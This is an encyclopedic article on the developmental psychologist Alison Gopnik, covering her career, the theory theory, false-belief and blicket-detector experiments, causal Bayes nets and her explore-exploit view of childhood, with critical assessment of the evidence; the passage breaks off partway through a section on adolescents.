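# Alison Gopnik: career, research on children's learning, and work on AI

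## Education and career: McGill, Oxford, Toronto and Berkeley

Alison Gopnik (born June 16, 1955, in Philadelphia) is an American psychologist and philosopher who studies how young children learn. She is professor of psychology and affiliate professor of philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, where she has taught since 1988. Her website also lists her as a member of the university's AI research group. Psychologists know her best for the theory theory, the view that children's everyday knowledge consists of theories, which they revise in light of evidence, as scientists do. She is known to a wider public for *The Scientist in the Crib* (1999), later popular books and a column in *The Wall Street Journal*.

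### The problem of knowledge

Throughout her career, Gopnik has studied what she calls the problem of knowledge, which is how people learn so much about the world from so little sensory data. In *An interview with Alison Gopnik, PhD* (Johnson, 2020), she said that all we receive from outside is "a stream of photons hitting our retinas" and small disturbances of air in our ears. From this, people learn about objects, other minds and eventually quarks. Gopnik studies children because they do most of the early learning, so anyone who wants to know how it happens should watch them.

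When Gopnik took up the question in the 1970s, philosophers and psychologists already had several answers. The oldest is nativism, the view that much of the knowledge is innate. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates points out that nobody has ever seen two perfectly equal sticks, yet everyone can judge that a given pair falls short of equality. He concludes that the idea of equality must have been in the soul before birth. In the modern version, as Horgan describes it in *The Child Psychologist*, evolution encoded the knowledge in the genes and experience only activates it. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the most influential nativist argument. Children hear a limited and often garbled sample of sentences that countless grammars would fit, yet children in the same community converge on much the same grammar. Chomsky concluded that they must start with tight innate limits on what a grammar can be.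 Whatever its merits for language, the argument does not extend to everything people know. Natural selection might have given infants some notion of a solid object, but it can hardly have given them particle physics, which people also worked out from the light and sound that reached their senses.

Empiricists held that the mind starts with very little and registers which experiences go together. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, traced even the idea of a cause to a habit of expecting one event after another, and the behaviourist psychologists of the twentieth century built a theory of learning on such associations. The appeal of this view is that an associative learner can learn almost anything. But a record of which things have occurred together does not amount to a belief that a toy still exists inside a closed drawer, and it is not enough by itself to distinguish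 a cause from something that merely accompanies the effect.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget disagreed with both. He argued that children build their knowledge by acting on things and rebuild it when the results do not fit, a view often called constructivism. A young baby will not search for a toy covered with a cloth, but by around eighteen months the same child can work out where a toy has gone without having seen it move. Piaget thought the child's concept of an object had itself changed, which would be unexpected if knowledge were innate and fixed, or just a growing list of associations. He was much better at describing such changes than at explaining what drives them, and Gopnik began her own research with that question.

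### From Plato to McGill

Gopnik traces her interest in children to reading Plato at about the age of ten. In a 2020 radio interview, On Being's *The Evolutionary Power of Children and Teenagers*, she recalled that Socrates and his friends in the *Phaedo* discuss at length where the soul could come from. She thought it was obvious that people have children and pass a soul on to them, but as she remembered it, nobody mentioned children in that part of the dialogue. She came to think that most later Western philosophers had also left children out of their moral arguments and their accounts of where knowledge comes from. Gopnik calls this a "formation story/myth", which is probably a fair label for a memory more than fifty years old. She was also the eldest of six children born within eleven years and spent much of her childhood looking after the younger ones, which she connects with her later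 work on who cares for children.

In her magazine essay *How an 18th-Century Philosopher Helped Solve My Midlife Crisis*, Gopnik (2015) wrote that she discovered cognitive science and analytic philosophy at sixteen and knew at once that she wanted that kind of intellectual life. She took a BA in both subjects at McGill University in Montreal in 1975, with philosophy as the larger part. She planned to become a philosopher who thought about children. According to the On Being interview, people in philosophy in the 1970s looked at her as if she were "kind of crazy" to think that philosophy and children belonged together.

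### Oxford and the words that are not names

Interviewers tend to introduce Gopnik as a philosopher who moved to psychology, and she explains the move with a joke. At Oxford, she says, she could spend her life with disinterested seekers after truth or with spoiled narcissists who demanded that women take care of them. The first group was the babies and the second was the Oxford philosophers, so she chose the babies. When she told the joke to On Being, she immediately added that it was "a little unfair". Told decades later, it also makes the break sound cleaner than it was. Her Oxford doctorate (D.Phil.), completed in 1980, was in experimental psychology. Her supervisors were Gillian Cohen and Jerome Bruner, an American psychologist who had helped to found the study of cognition and was then working at Oxford. She told Johnson that doctoral students at the time were expected to pursue whatever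 they found most interesting, with little thought for the supervisor's grant.

Gopnik's interests were still partly philosophical. Gopnik (1980), in *The Development of Non-Nominal Expressions in 12-24 Month Old Children*, described the original motive for the thesis as "rather abstract and philosophical". Most philosophers, psychologists and parents believed that children's first words are names. Naming is only a small part of what adults do with language, and she wanted to know when and how children get beyond it. Then she read *One Word at a Time* (1973), Lois Bloom's study of a single child's early speech, and found that the common belief about first words was false. That child's first words included "no", "gone", "uh-oh", "up" and "there". The same words appeared in other records of early speech, and no one had a general account of what they meant, or whether they meant anything.

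Gopnik took toys and recording equipment to the homes of nine children. She audiotaped three of them for an hour every fortnight, from their first words until they began to put two words together. She videotaped the other six monthly, three of them from 15 to 21 months of age and three from 18 to 24 months. For each word, she listed the situations in which a child said it and looked for what those situations had in common, a method Bloom had used before her.

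The common factors were surprisingly abstract. Children said "there" when a jigsaw piece went into its place, and also when they hit a tower of blocks and it fell down. The two scenes look nothing alike, but in both the child's plan has worked. Children said "oh dear" when a plan failed, and "more" when they intended to repeat one. They first used "no" to refuse and to protest, and only later to deny that something was true. They said "gone" when they were searching for a thing, when a thing vanished, when they emptied a container and when an object suddenly changed into something else. At first they tended to use it for disappearances they had brought about themselves, and later for any disappearance. Gopnik concluded that "gone" meant roughly that an object exists but the child cannot perceive it. A simple theory in which children learn a word by pairing its sound with a look or a feel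 has trouble explaining this, because being gone has no particular look or feel.

The nine children were using the words between roughly 15 and 21 months, and experiments on infants suggested that the ideas behind these words take shape only at about eighteen months. Even more surprisingly, then, the children seemed to be talking about things they were still working out, rather than things they had understood for months. Gopnik proposed that a child with a puzzle attends to whatever adults say in puzzling situations. If adults say "there" over the jigsaw and again over the fallen tower, the repeated word is a clue that the two events have something in common, and it may help the child to see what. She called this a Vygotskyan view, after Lev Vygotsky, the Soviet psychologist who held that language shapes thought as it develops. She contrasted it with the more common Piagetian view, in which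 children form a concept first and attach a word to it afterwards. She thought Piaget's observations were "usually not wrong" but incomplete.

One chapter of the thesis is philosophy of language. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam had recently argued that a word such as "gold" refers to the substance itself, whatever its nature turns out to be, rather than to a list of features like yellow and shiny. Gopnik argued that, if they were right, even a child's first names for things require the idea of an object as something independent of anyone's experience of it, and that this idea, too, develops during the second year. The thesis does not yet contain the theory theory, but its long abstract uses some of the same vocabulary, describing the child's "theories of the world" as constantly changing.

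Gopnik compared the thesis to a wedding cake, with each tier of argument a little further from its empirical base. That base, a record of what nine children said and when, is solid but small. For the age at which the concepts develop, she relied on other people's experiments with other infants, and where she had no direct evidence, she used what she called logical reconstruction. The coincidence at eighteen months between the children's words and the concepts therefore came from comparing different groups of children.

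Gopnik next tested the same children on both the words and the ideas, working with Andrew Meltzoff, an American psychologist of infancy whom she had thanked in her thesis for "endless letters and discussions". Their main tool was a hiding game. The experimenter closes a hand around a toy, slides the hand under a cloth, leaves the toy there and shows the child the empty hand. The child never sees the toy reach its hiding place and has to infer where it is. In a harder, serial version, the closed hand passes under several cloths in turn. In *Semantic and cognitive development in 15- to 21-month-old children*, published in 1984, Gopnik and Meltzoff reported that children acquire "gone" after they can solve the simple version and before they can solve the serial one. This timing would be expected if the word belongs to a concept the child is still developing. They also looked for a similar link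 between words for success and failure and the child's skill at finding means to an end, such as using a tool to get a toy.

In 1986 the two gave the name "specificity hypothesis" to their idea that learning particular words is linked to solving particular problems. If some toddlers were just quicker at everything, progress on any task would predict learning any word, and the link would be weak evidence about how language and thought affect each other. A specific link between "gone" and tasks with hidden objects is harder to explain by general quickness.

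It still leaves open whether the word or the idea comes first. Also in 1986, other experimenters tried teaching new words to children at two stages in the understanding of hidden objects. The more advanced children learned words for objects, visible movements and invisible movements equally well. The less advanced children learned the words for objects and visible movements but not those for invisible movements. Children thus seem to need some grasp of hidden objects before they can learn words for invisible movements, which is the order Piaget proposed. The thesis had allowed for this, since it held that children cannot learn a word for an idea far beyond them. Neither the hiding games nor the word lessons provided the evidence needed for its bolder claim, that learning the word then helps the child develop the idea.

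### Toronto, Berkeley and Hume

After Oxford, Gopnik lectured in London, held a postdoctoral post at the Ontario Institute for Studies in Education in Toronto, and taught at Scarborough College, part of the University of Toronto, until 1988. She has been at Berkeley since then, and it was there that she did most of the experiments she is known for, on children's theories and their grasp of cause and effect.

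Gopnik has also continued to work in philosophy. Besides holding her affiliate professorship, she has served as president of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology. She is currently working on a project about the economics and philosophy of caregiving, which she discussed in the October 2025 Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*. More surprisingly, she has contributed a piece of archival history.

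It concerns Hume, whom Horgan counts among Gopnik's intellectual heroes. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume reported that whenever he looked inward for a self, he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. Buddhists have a very similar doctrine that the self is an illusion. Gopnik noticed the resemblance while reading about Buddhism during a period of depression, and began to wonder whether it was a coincidence. The standard assumption was that Hume, as a young Scot in the 1730s, could not have known anything about Buddhist philosophy.

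Her answer centers on La Flèche, a town in France. Hume moved there in 1734 and began the *Treatise* there at the age of 23, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*. In *Could David Hume Have Known about Buddhism?* (2009), Gopnik drew attention to Charles François Dolu, a Jesuit missionary with a wide knowledge of other religions. Dolu lived at the town's Jesuit college from 1723 to 1740, overlapping with Hume's stay. He had encountered Theravada Buddhism at first hand in Siam, as a member of a French embassy in 1687 and 1688. In 1727 he had also talked with Ippolito Desideri, another Jesuit, who had made a long study of Tibetan Buddhism in Tibet. La Flèche was thus one of the few places in Europe where Hume could have heard about Buddhist ideas.

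Gopnik concludes in her abstract that it is "at least possible" that Hume heard about Buddhism through the Jesuit Dolu, which establishes an opportunity but not an influence. Rozemberg (2023), in *Notizie Istoriche Del Tibet*, compared two hypotheses of Eastern influence on the *Treatise* and judged Gopnik's the more plausible. Hume may also have reached his view of the self without Eastern influence. A philosopher who accepts only ideas that he can trace to some impression may well look for an impression of the self and find none. Gopnik's website lists the paper under "Historical Detective Stories", next to a later one about Lewis Carroll and a yew tree, which she wrote with the computer scientist Alvy Ray Smith.

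### Honours

Gopnik received most of her major awards late in her career and within a few years of each other. For basic science, she won the William James Award of the Association for Psychological Science in 2022 and the Rumelhart Prize, given for work on the theoretical foundations of cognitive science, in 2024. The National Academy of Sciences elected her a member in 2025. Its biographical note also lists a lifetime achievement award from the Society for Research in Child Development and the American Psychological Association's award for distinguished scientific contributions. She won the Bradford Washburn Award (2017) and the Carl Sagan Prize (2021) for communicating science to the public. She was president of the Association for Psychological Science in 2022–23.

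In 2020, before she had received most of her scientific awards, Gopnik told Johnson that other psychologists had long played down the study of children because women did so much of it. She had wanted to show that such work can reveal as much about the mind as philosophy does, and felt that she had succeeded, though "still not quite as much as I might want".

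## The child as scientist: the theory theory and its experiments

Piaget had left open what drives the changes in children's thinking, and Gopnik's answer was failed predictions. Susan Carey, Josef Perner, Henry Wellman and other psychologists developed versions of the theory theory at about the same time. Gopnik's version is one of the boldest, because she holds that children and scientists learn by the same mental processes.

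### What makes it a theory

Gopnik and Wellman, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, used the word "theory" more strictly than most people do in "Why the Child's Theory of Mind Really Is a Theory" (1992). Gopnik and Meltzoff spelled out the criteria in their book *Words, Thoughts, and Theories* (1997). A theory is abstract, because it explains what people see in terms of things they cannot see, such as gravity or a belief. Its ideas are coherent, so changing one affects the others. It describes causes, so people can use it to make predictions about situations they have never met. It can also be revised, though seldom quickly. A scientist whose result conflicts with a theory may ignore the result at first, then patch the theory, and give it up only when a better one is available. Gopnik and Meltzoff expected children to revise their theories in much the same way.

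Much knowledge fails these tests. A child who has learned the restaurant routine knows that food comes after ordering, but may not know what to expect if the cook is ill. An innate module, a specialised mental system that experience can trigger but not overturn, would also fail, however abstract its contents.

In their 1992 paper, Gopnik and Wellman applied the idea to theory of mind, the everyday understanding that people have beliefs, desires and perceptions that explain what they do. On their account, two-year-olds explain actions by what people want and see. Three-year-olds begin to mention beliefs, but mostly fall back on the earlier explanation. By about five, children have reorganized their explanations around the idea that people act on their beliefs about the world, which may be false. The 1997 book extended the argument to children's understanding of objects and of kinds of things.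 It also proposed that babies are born with starting theories, which they then revise.

Leslie (2000), a psychologist who favours innate mechanisms, doubted that the word "theory" added much. If a theory is just abstract knowledge and opinion, people obviously acquire theories, about ghosts and the night sky as well as minds. He also argued that a child needs the concept of belief before forming any theory about when beliefs are false. Supporters of the theory theory therefore have to show that children's ideas change the way theories do, and in response to evidence.

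### Pencils in the candy box

Gopnik and Janet Astington, a psychologist in Toronto, published the best-known of Gopnik's theory-of-mind experiments in 1988. They showed preschool children a Smarties box that turned out to hold a pencil, and a sponge that looked like a rock, which the children could then squeeze. According to the thesis *Interpersonal influences on young children's understanding of mind*, they asked the children what they had first thought the object was, what another child would think it was, and how its appearance differed from what it really was.

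Most three-year-olds gave the wrong answer about their own earlier belief, and very few five-year-olds did. According to Barreau (1999), 70% of three-year-olds say they had expected pencils all along, though in the usual procedure they have said "Smarties" aloud only moments before.

A later experiment by Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter gave evidence against the obvious explanation, forgetting. They put children into one mental state, changed it, and asked them to report the first. Three-year-olds did well when the state was a pretence, an image or a perception. They did worse with desires and intentions, and worst with beliefs. A general failure of memory should have affected all of these. Gopnik and Slaughter concluded that three-year-olds have trouble understanding that a mind represents the world and can represent it wrongly.

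In *How we know our minds* (1993), Gopnik argued that people may work out their own beliefs with the help of a theory, as they do other people's. Adults feel that they know their own thoughts directly and have to infer other people's, but this feeling of direct access may be an illusion if three-year-olds make similar mistakes about both.

That conclusion now looks less secure. It fits best if children find questions about their own beliefs and other people's equally hard, and a 2001 meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues found no significant difference. In *Growing out of your own mind* (2023), David Sobel, a Brown University psychologist who had worked with Gopnik on some of her later experiments, reexamined the question using 91 papers and datasets. He found that three-year-olds did better on their own past beliefs than on other people's false ones, while older children showed the reverse.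 A separate dataset of over 1,200 children gave the same pattern. *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding of their own representational change over others' false belief* (2026) complicates this pattern, because the 316 children in its first study were nearly four and a half on average and still did better on their own beliefs. Children still improve greatly between three and five, but these findings suggest that they have some access to their own minds that a single theory, applied equally to themselves and others, leaves out.

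Gopnik (2004), in *Finding our inner scientist*, described an experiment that tested whether evidence causes this improvement. The experimenters took children who did not yet understand false beliefs and showed them that, contrary to their predictions, a person who sees only the closed box says that it holds candy. A month later, these children were more likely to understand false beliefs than children who had not seen such evidence. This result is hard to explain if the change at age four comes from maturation alone. It is weaker support for the theory theory in particular, because almost any account of learning allows children to learn from being wrong.

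### Broccoli and crackers

If children build their theory of mind in stages, they should understand differences in desire before differences in belief. In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested toddlers too young to answer questions. The final sample had 81 children aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. Each child could taste goldfish crackers and raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tried both foods, saying "Eww!" for one and "Mmm!" for the other. She held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

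For half the children, the experimenter's tastes matched their own. For the other half, she liked the broccoli, so to give her what she wanted, a child had to offer a food that most toddlers dislike. Of the children in this second group who gave her anything, 69% of the 18-month-olds gave her broccoli, while 87% of the 14-month-olds gave her crackers.

Summaries of this famous experiment tend to be tidier than its data. Gopnik wrote in 2004 that 14-month-olds "always" gave the crackers, but 68% of them gave nothing, as did 30% of the 18-month-olds. The reported totals imply that only eight 14-month-olds responded when the experimenter wanted broccoli, and that seven of them offered crackers. When the experimenter's taste differed from the child's, the younger half of the 18-month-olds offered the wrong food 50% of the time and the older half 8%. The sudden change between 14 and 18 months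 may therefore be a change at around 18 months, among children who were willing to share.

A child could also have offered broccoli just to see the happy face again. Repacholi and Gopnik replied that younger children should then have done the same, and that the toddlers found the disgusted face at least as interesting, often laughing at it. Their reply is reasonable, though it relies on the few 14-month-olds who responded. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) called the experiment seminal but noted conflicting evidence on when children come to understand desires.

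### From theories to causal maps

By the mid-1990s, Gopnik could describe how children's ideas change but could not explain how a child gets from evidence to a better theory. Philosophers of science had studied how evidence confirms or refutes a hypothesis, but they had little to say about where new hypotheses come from.

Gopnik drew on the study of vision. The eye receives flat images, and the brain uses assumptions about light and geometry to infer the solid objects that produced them. In *A theory of causal learning in children*, Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues (2004) proposed that children solve a similar problem for causes. Children observe which events go together and use assumptions about how causes produce such patterns to infer a "causal map". Their main tool in the proposal was the causal Bayes net, which computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers, including Glymour, had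 developed over the previous two decades.

A causal Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never loop back, together with the probability of each event given its direct causes. It assumes that once an event's direct causes are known, nothing else in the diagram except its effects helps to predict it.

Gopnik and colleagues explained the idea with the example of someone who notices that they sleep badly after drinking wine. Perhaps they drink wine because they go to parties, and the wine causes the insomnia. Or perhaps the parties lead to the drinking but also cause the insomnia directly, because the excitement keeps the person awake, and the wine is harmless.

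An example with invented numbers illustrates why the difference matters. Suppose that parties cause both the wine drinking and the bad sleep, and that the person goes to a party on half of all evenings. They drink wine at 80% of parties and on 20% of quiet evenings. They sleep badly after 60% of parties and 10% of quiet evenings, whatever they drink. Of the evenings with wine, 80% are party evenings, so the chance of a bad night is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. On evenings without wine it is only 20%, so someone who sees the person drink wine has good reason to think a bad night more likely.

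Now suppose the person gives up wine but keeps going to parties. Half of all evenings are still party evenings, so the chance of a bad night is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%. It would also be 35% if they drank every evening, so giving up wine doesn't help the insomnia. In the diagram, an intervention removes the arrows leading into whatever was changed. Here it removes the arrow from parties to wine, because parties no longer determine whether the person drinks. An evening without wine used to mean that there was probably no party, but it doesn't once the person has decided not to drink.

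One can sometimes tell the two diagrams apart without giving anything up. If parties cause the insomnia, bad nights will be equally common after parties with and without wine. In probability notation, Pr(wine, insomnia | party) = Pr(wine | party) × Pr(insomnia | party). If wine is the cause, bad nights will be more common after parties with wine than after parties without it. Scientists do something similar when they control for a confounding factor. Gopnik and colleagues suggested that young children do it too, unconsciously and in a more limited way.

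### The blicket detector

To test this, Gopnik needed causes that no child could already know about. The blicket detector is a box that lights up or plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. Gopnik and Sobel introduced it in 2000 and found that young children would group blocks by their effect on the box even when the blocks looked different.

In 2001, Gopnik, Sobel, Glymour and Laura Schulz used the box to test whether children could tell causes from things that merely accompany them. In one condition, block A set off the box by itself, block B did not, and the two together set it off twice. In the other, A worked by itself three times out of three and B two times out of three. The box lit up on two of B's three turns in both conditions, so a child who only counted how often B and the light went together would judge B the same way in each. The children were much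 more likely to call B a blicket in the second condition, where B had set off the box without A.

In a further experiment in 2004, Sobel, Gopnik and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum showed three- and four-year-olds two blocks setting off the box together, and then one of the blocks setting it off alone. They tested what the children would conclude about the other block (described in Sobel, 2011).

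Bayesian inference gives an exact answer. Suppose that each block has a one-in-three chance of being a blicket, independently of the other, and that only blickets set off the box, with one being enough. There are four possibilities, and each demonstration rules some out. Bayesian inference then scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add to one again.

| Which blocks are blickets | At the start | After A and B together set off the box | After A alone sets it off |
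|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Only A | 2/9 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Only B | 2/9 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Neither | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Chance that B is a blicket** | **1/3** | **3/5** | **1/3** |

After the first demonstration, the probability that B is a blicket rises from 1/3 to 3/5. When A then works on its own, the probability for B falls back to 1/3, even though B was not part of the second demonstration, because A is enough to explain the first result. If A had failed on its own, B would certainly have been a blicket.

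In a simple associative model, by contrast, B gains strength when it appears with the light, and its strength changes only on trials where B is present. The model therefore predicts that B will seem just as likely to be a blicket whether A later works alone or fails alone. But the children were much less willing to call B a blicket when A had worked alone than when it had failed, though the three-year-olds' answers fitted the Bayesian prediction less well than the four-year-olds'.

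More elaborate associative models can weaken the association for an absent block, so the team added another test. In the table, the chance that B is a blicket returns to its starting value, whatever that value is. Children should therefore still think B is probably a blicket if they have learned that blickets are common, but not if they have learned that they are rare. Four-year-olds answered this way, but three-year-olds did not.

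Children can also produce the evidence themselves. Schulz, then Gopnik's student, built a toy with two gears and a switch. If gear B turns without A, but A does not turn without B, then B must be moving A. A hidden camera filmed four-year-olds left alone with the toy. They removed gears and flicked the switch until they had the evidence they needed. According to Gopnik, they could also solve the problem by watching an adult do the same.

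### Infants who seem to pass

The candy-box experiment suggests that children do not understand false beliefs until about four. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010), in *False-belief understanding in infants*, argued that this is far too late. In the older tasks, researchers ask the child a direct question, while in newer ones they observe what infants do spontaneously, such as whether they look longer when someone searches for an object where that person should not expect it to be. On this evidence, infants in their second year already attribute false beliefs to others. Bloom and German (2000) had earlier argued that a child can fail the standard task for reasons that have little to do with theory of mind, such as the difficulty of the question.

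Three-year-olds have not always passed easier versions of the task. The thesis on interpersonal influences describes an experiment in which they watched a film of a clown replacing a woman's crayons with rocks while she was out. They remembered the story almost perfectly, but only 25% of their answers about her belief were correct. A simpler version raised this to 47%, which was no better than chance.

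The infant results have also become harder to rely on. Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) repeated four influential tasks that measure where people look in anticipation. Only one reliably gave the original result, and it stopped doing so once they removed confounds. Other laboratories have had mixed success with infants. By contrast, many studies have found the change in children's answers at around four, but its meaning is less certain. Children old enough to pass the false-belief task can fail when the belief is true, as the title of *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (2025) indicates. This is odd if they have just grasped what a belief is.

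A theory theorist could accept some early understanding of false beliefs, since Gopnik and Meltzoff never thought babies start from nothing. But if one-year-olds understood them fully, the theory theory would lose its best example of children replacing one theory with another. The current evidence is too unreliable to show that they do.

### Toddlers without laboratories

Gopnik once wrote that "the greatness of individual scientists would literally come from their childishness". The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols quoted the remark in *Theory Theory To The Max*, their critical review of the 1997 book. In 2002, they and five colleagues argued in "The Baby in the Lab-Coat" that scientists get most of their beliefs, and their standards of evidence, from other people. These standards vary between cultures and change over time. In their view, a theory of how a toddler learns about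 blocks leaves this out. It also has trouble explaining why modern science is only a few centuries old when human brains have changed little since the Pleistocene.

Gopnik has replied that science adds a great deal to an ability everyone has. Scientists have instruments and the time to collect evidence that nobody would come across in daily life. They also have formal methods, which she described in 2004 as a check on assumptions that children make without noticing. Children tend to assume that a few examples are representative, an assumption that statistics courses teach scientists to question.

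This seems right, but it makes the claim more modest. The child's ability may be necessary for science without explaining why science works so well. Carey, in another reply to Gopnik, pointed out that psychologists who accept the comparison also take on a difficult problem from the history of science, which is how to tell a real change of concepts from a steady accumulation of facts. The blicket experiments do not help with this, because a child who works out which block is a blicket has learned a new fact and needs no new concept of a cause.

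### Can a Bayesian model be wrong?

Critics of Bayesian psychology complain that its models can fit almost any behaviour. The modeller chooses which hypotheses a person is assumed to consider and how probable each one is at the start. If the person does something unexpected, changing these assumptions will often make the behaviour look rational.

The test with common and rare blickets is a good but limited answer to the critics. The experimenters set the starting probabilities themselves by showing the children how many blocks were blickets, and the model then made a testable prediction, which failed for three-year-olds. Sobel has since argued that children's inferences depend on the causal knowledge they already have. That may well explain the younger children's answers, but it is also the sort of adjustment the critics object to unless someone measures that knowledge separately.

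Gopnik has made a similar complaint about a rival, Karl Friston's theory that people interpret the world and act so as to minimise surprise. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked her about it on Conversations with Tyler in 2025, she called it "very underspecified" and worried that its mathematics could end up accounting for everything.

Cowen also asked whether scientists are Bayesian, since most of those he observes are stubborn. Gopnik answered that they are in practice, if not in what they say about themselves, and that children are often better Bayesians. Someone with strong evidence for a view should need a lot of evidence to give it up, so some stubbornness is rational. She added that a field may do best with some people who stick with the accepted theory and others who follow the latest evidence.

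Cowen objected that scientists who change their minds tend to move a little in one direction, then a little further in the same direction. A Bayesian's changes of mind should not be predictable, because anyone who expects to be more convinced next year should be more convinced now. Gopnik replied that small steps are one way to search for an answer and wild guesses another, and that scientists need both. Her reply may describe well how scientists search, but it does not show that they are Bayesian.

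## Childhood as exploration: the popular books and the newspaper column

Gopnik's contrast between small steps and wild guesses in her answer to Cowen comes from her later work on why human childhood lasts so long. She thinks children are specialised for the wild guesses and adults for using the results. Her three popular books show how she came to this view. In 1999 she was mostly interested in what babies have in common with scientists, and by 2016 in how children differ from adults.

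### From the crib to the lantern

Gopnik wrote *The Scientist in the Crib* (1999) with Meltzoff and Patricia Kuhl, who studies how infants learn speech. They argue that babies learn so much because they start with some knowledge, have powerful ways of revising it, and live among adults who teach them without trying to. For example, young infants can tell apart speech sounds in languages they have never heard. By their first birthday, they are better at the distinctions their own language uses and worse at many others. Adults talk to them in a slow, sing-song voice that exaggerates the differences between vowels, most without realizing it.

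Later evidence has been less favorable to the claim about what babies know at birth. In 1977 Meltzoff reported that newborns copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, which suggested that babies are born with some sense of how their own bodies correspond to other people's. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly in their first weeks and found no imitation, a conclusion that Meltzoff disputes.

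In *The Philosophical Baby* (2009), which she wrote alone, Gopnik turned to imagination and consciousness. She argues that people can change their lives and societies because they can imagine alternatives, and that children practise imagining them when they pretend. She writes that children are "the R&D department of the human species", while adults are production and marketing.

In the book, she argues that babies are in some ways more conscious than adults. She compares adult attention to a spotlight, which lights one place and leaves the rest dark, and a baby's attention to a lantern, which lights everything nearby. On Conversations with Tyler, she explained that she meant awareness of one's surroundings, and that a professor thinking hard at a desk has very little of it. She compared babies to adults on a first visit to Paris, who notice everything because it is all new.

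The evidence for lantern consciousness is very indirect. At a 2016 talk that Horgan attended, Gopnik supported the idea with a graph of the connections between brain cells, which multiply in early life before the brain prunes many of them. But the number of connections does not show what anyone experiences. Memory experiments provide slightly more direct evidence, because young children remember things outside the focus of a task better than adults do. However, people can take in information without being vividly aware of it, and babies cannot report whether they are. The comparison with Paris relies on what the trip is like for adults.

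### Explore first, exploit later

In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) notes that chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, while children in forager societies take until at least fifteen. At rest, a four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the child's calories, compared with about 20% for an adult's. Gopnik suggests that a long childhood protects a kind of learning that adults are less good at, rather than simply being the time it takes to grow a large brain or learn adult skills.

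Gopnik's argument starts from the explore-exploit trade-off. Someone who goes back to a favourite restaurant gets a good meal but learns nothing. A new restaurant may be worse, but if it is better, the diner can keep going there. Exploring is therefore most useful early on, when there is most to learn and most time left to use what one learns. It is also most useful when mistakes do little harm, as in childhood, when adults provide food and protection. Among many birds and mammals, species with a longer period of immaturity tend to have larger brains and rely more on learning.

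Gopnik models growing up as simulated annealing, a method computer scientists use to look for a good solution when there are too many to check. A simpler method makes a small random change to its current solution, keeps the change if the result is better, and repeats. This is like climbing in fog by always stepping uphill, which leads to the top of a hill but perhaps not the highest one.

Simulated annealing gets around this by sometimes accepting a change for the worse. In the standard version, the probability of accepting a change that lowers the score by *d* is e^(−d/T), where *T* is the "temperature". For a loss of 2 points at a temperature of 10, the probability is about 82%, so the program explores almost freely. At a temperature of 0.5 it is under 2%, and the program moves almost entirely toward higher scores. The programmer starts with a high temperature and lowers it slowly, much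 as a metalworker heats metal and lets it cool.

Gopnik uses the idea more loosely. In her version, a hot learner jumps to very different ideas on little evidence, while a cool learner makes small adjustments to the current one. Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* that childhood and adolescence may be "evolution's way of performing simulated annealing". This is still an analogy, since no one can measure a child's temperature in this sense. Four-year-olds do behave more randomly than adults, but poor concentration could also explain that. To support the idea, researchers need tasks in which children's openness leads them to a right answer that adults miss.

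### A machine that needs two blocks

The best-known such task uses the blicket detector again. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues asked whether people could learn a general rule about how the box works in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (2014). Their main experiment included 74 children, aged about five on average, and 82 Berkeley undergraduates. Some participants saw a box that lit up for either of two particular blocks. Others saw one that lit up only when both blocks were on it. A comparison group had no training.

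Everyone then saw three new blocks, D, E and F. On its own, D failed to light up the box three times, and E failed once. The box lit up twice for D and F together and once for all three, but nobody tried F alone. If one blicket is enough to light up the box, F must be a blicket and D is not. If the box needs two blickets, D and F are both blickets.

After training on the two-block box, 92% of the children called D a blicket, compared with 25% of the adults. When the experimenters asked how to turn the box on, 21 of 25 children chose more than one block, while 18 of 28 adults chose only one, so the adults were not just using the word "blicket" more strictly. After training on the one-block box, children and adults gave much the same answers, which shows that the children were not saying yes to everything. A smaller experiment with 32 children found a similar but narrower gap, 63% to 22%.

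In 2017 Gopnik and colleagues extended the experiment to 266 new participants aged 6 to 14, with about 30 per condition in each age group. After the two-block training, 56% of 6- to 7-year-olds called D a blicket, as did 60% of 9- to 11-year-olds and 28% of 12- to 14-year-olds, who answered almost exactly like adults. The drop in adolescence is less certain than the one after preschool, because it did not appear reliably when participants chose which blocks to use.

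In *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015), Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas discussed two possible explanations for the children's success. Young minds may be more exploratory by nature, as the annealing model implies, or children may just know less and so have less reason to resist an odd conclusion. A Bayesian calculation with invented numbers shows how much of the difference the second explanation could account for. Suppose the evidence seen in training is 20 times as likely if the box needs two blocks as if it needs one. A child who starts with odds of 1 to 2 on the two-block rule ends with odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. An adult who starts at 1 to 50 ends at 20 to 50, or 29%. These figures are close to the real results, even though the child and the adult in the example reason in the same way.

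### Teenagers and trampolines

The second task in the 2017 study gives some evidence that ignorance is not the whole explanation. Participants watched two dolls play on or avoid toys such as a trampoline, then explained what the dolls did. Western adults tend to explain actions by personality ("she's brave") even when the situation explains them better ("the trampoline is safe"). In the crucial condition, both dolls played on one toy and both avoided the other, which suggests the toys made the difference. The researchers scored each participant from 0 to 2 for explanations that mentioned the situation.

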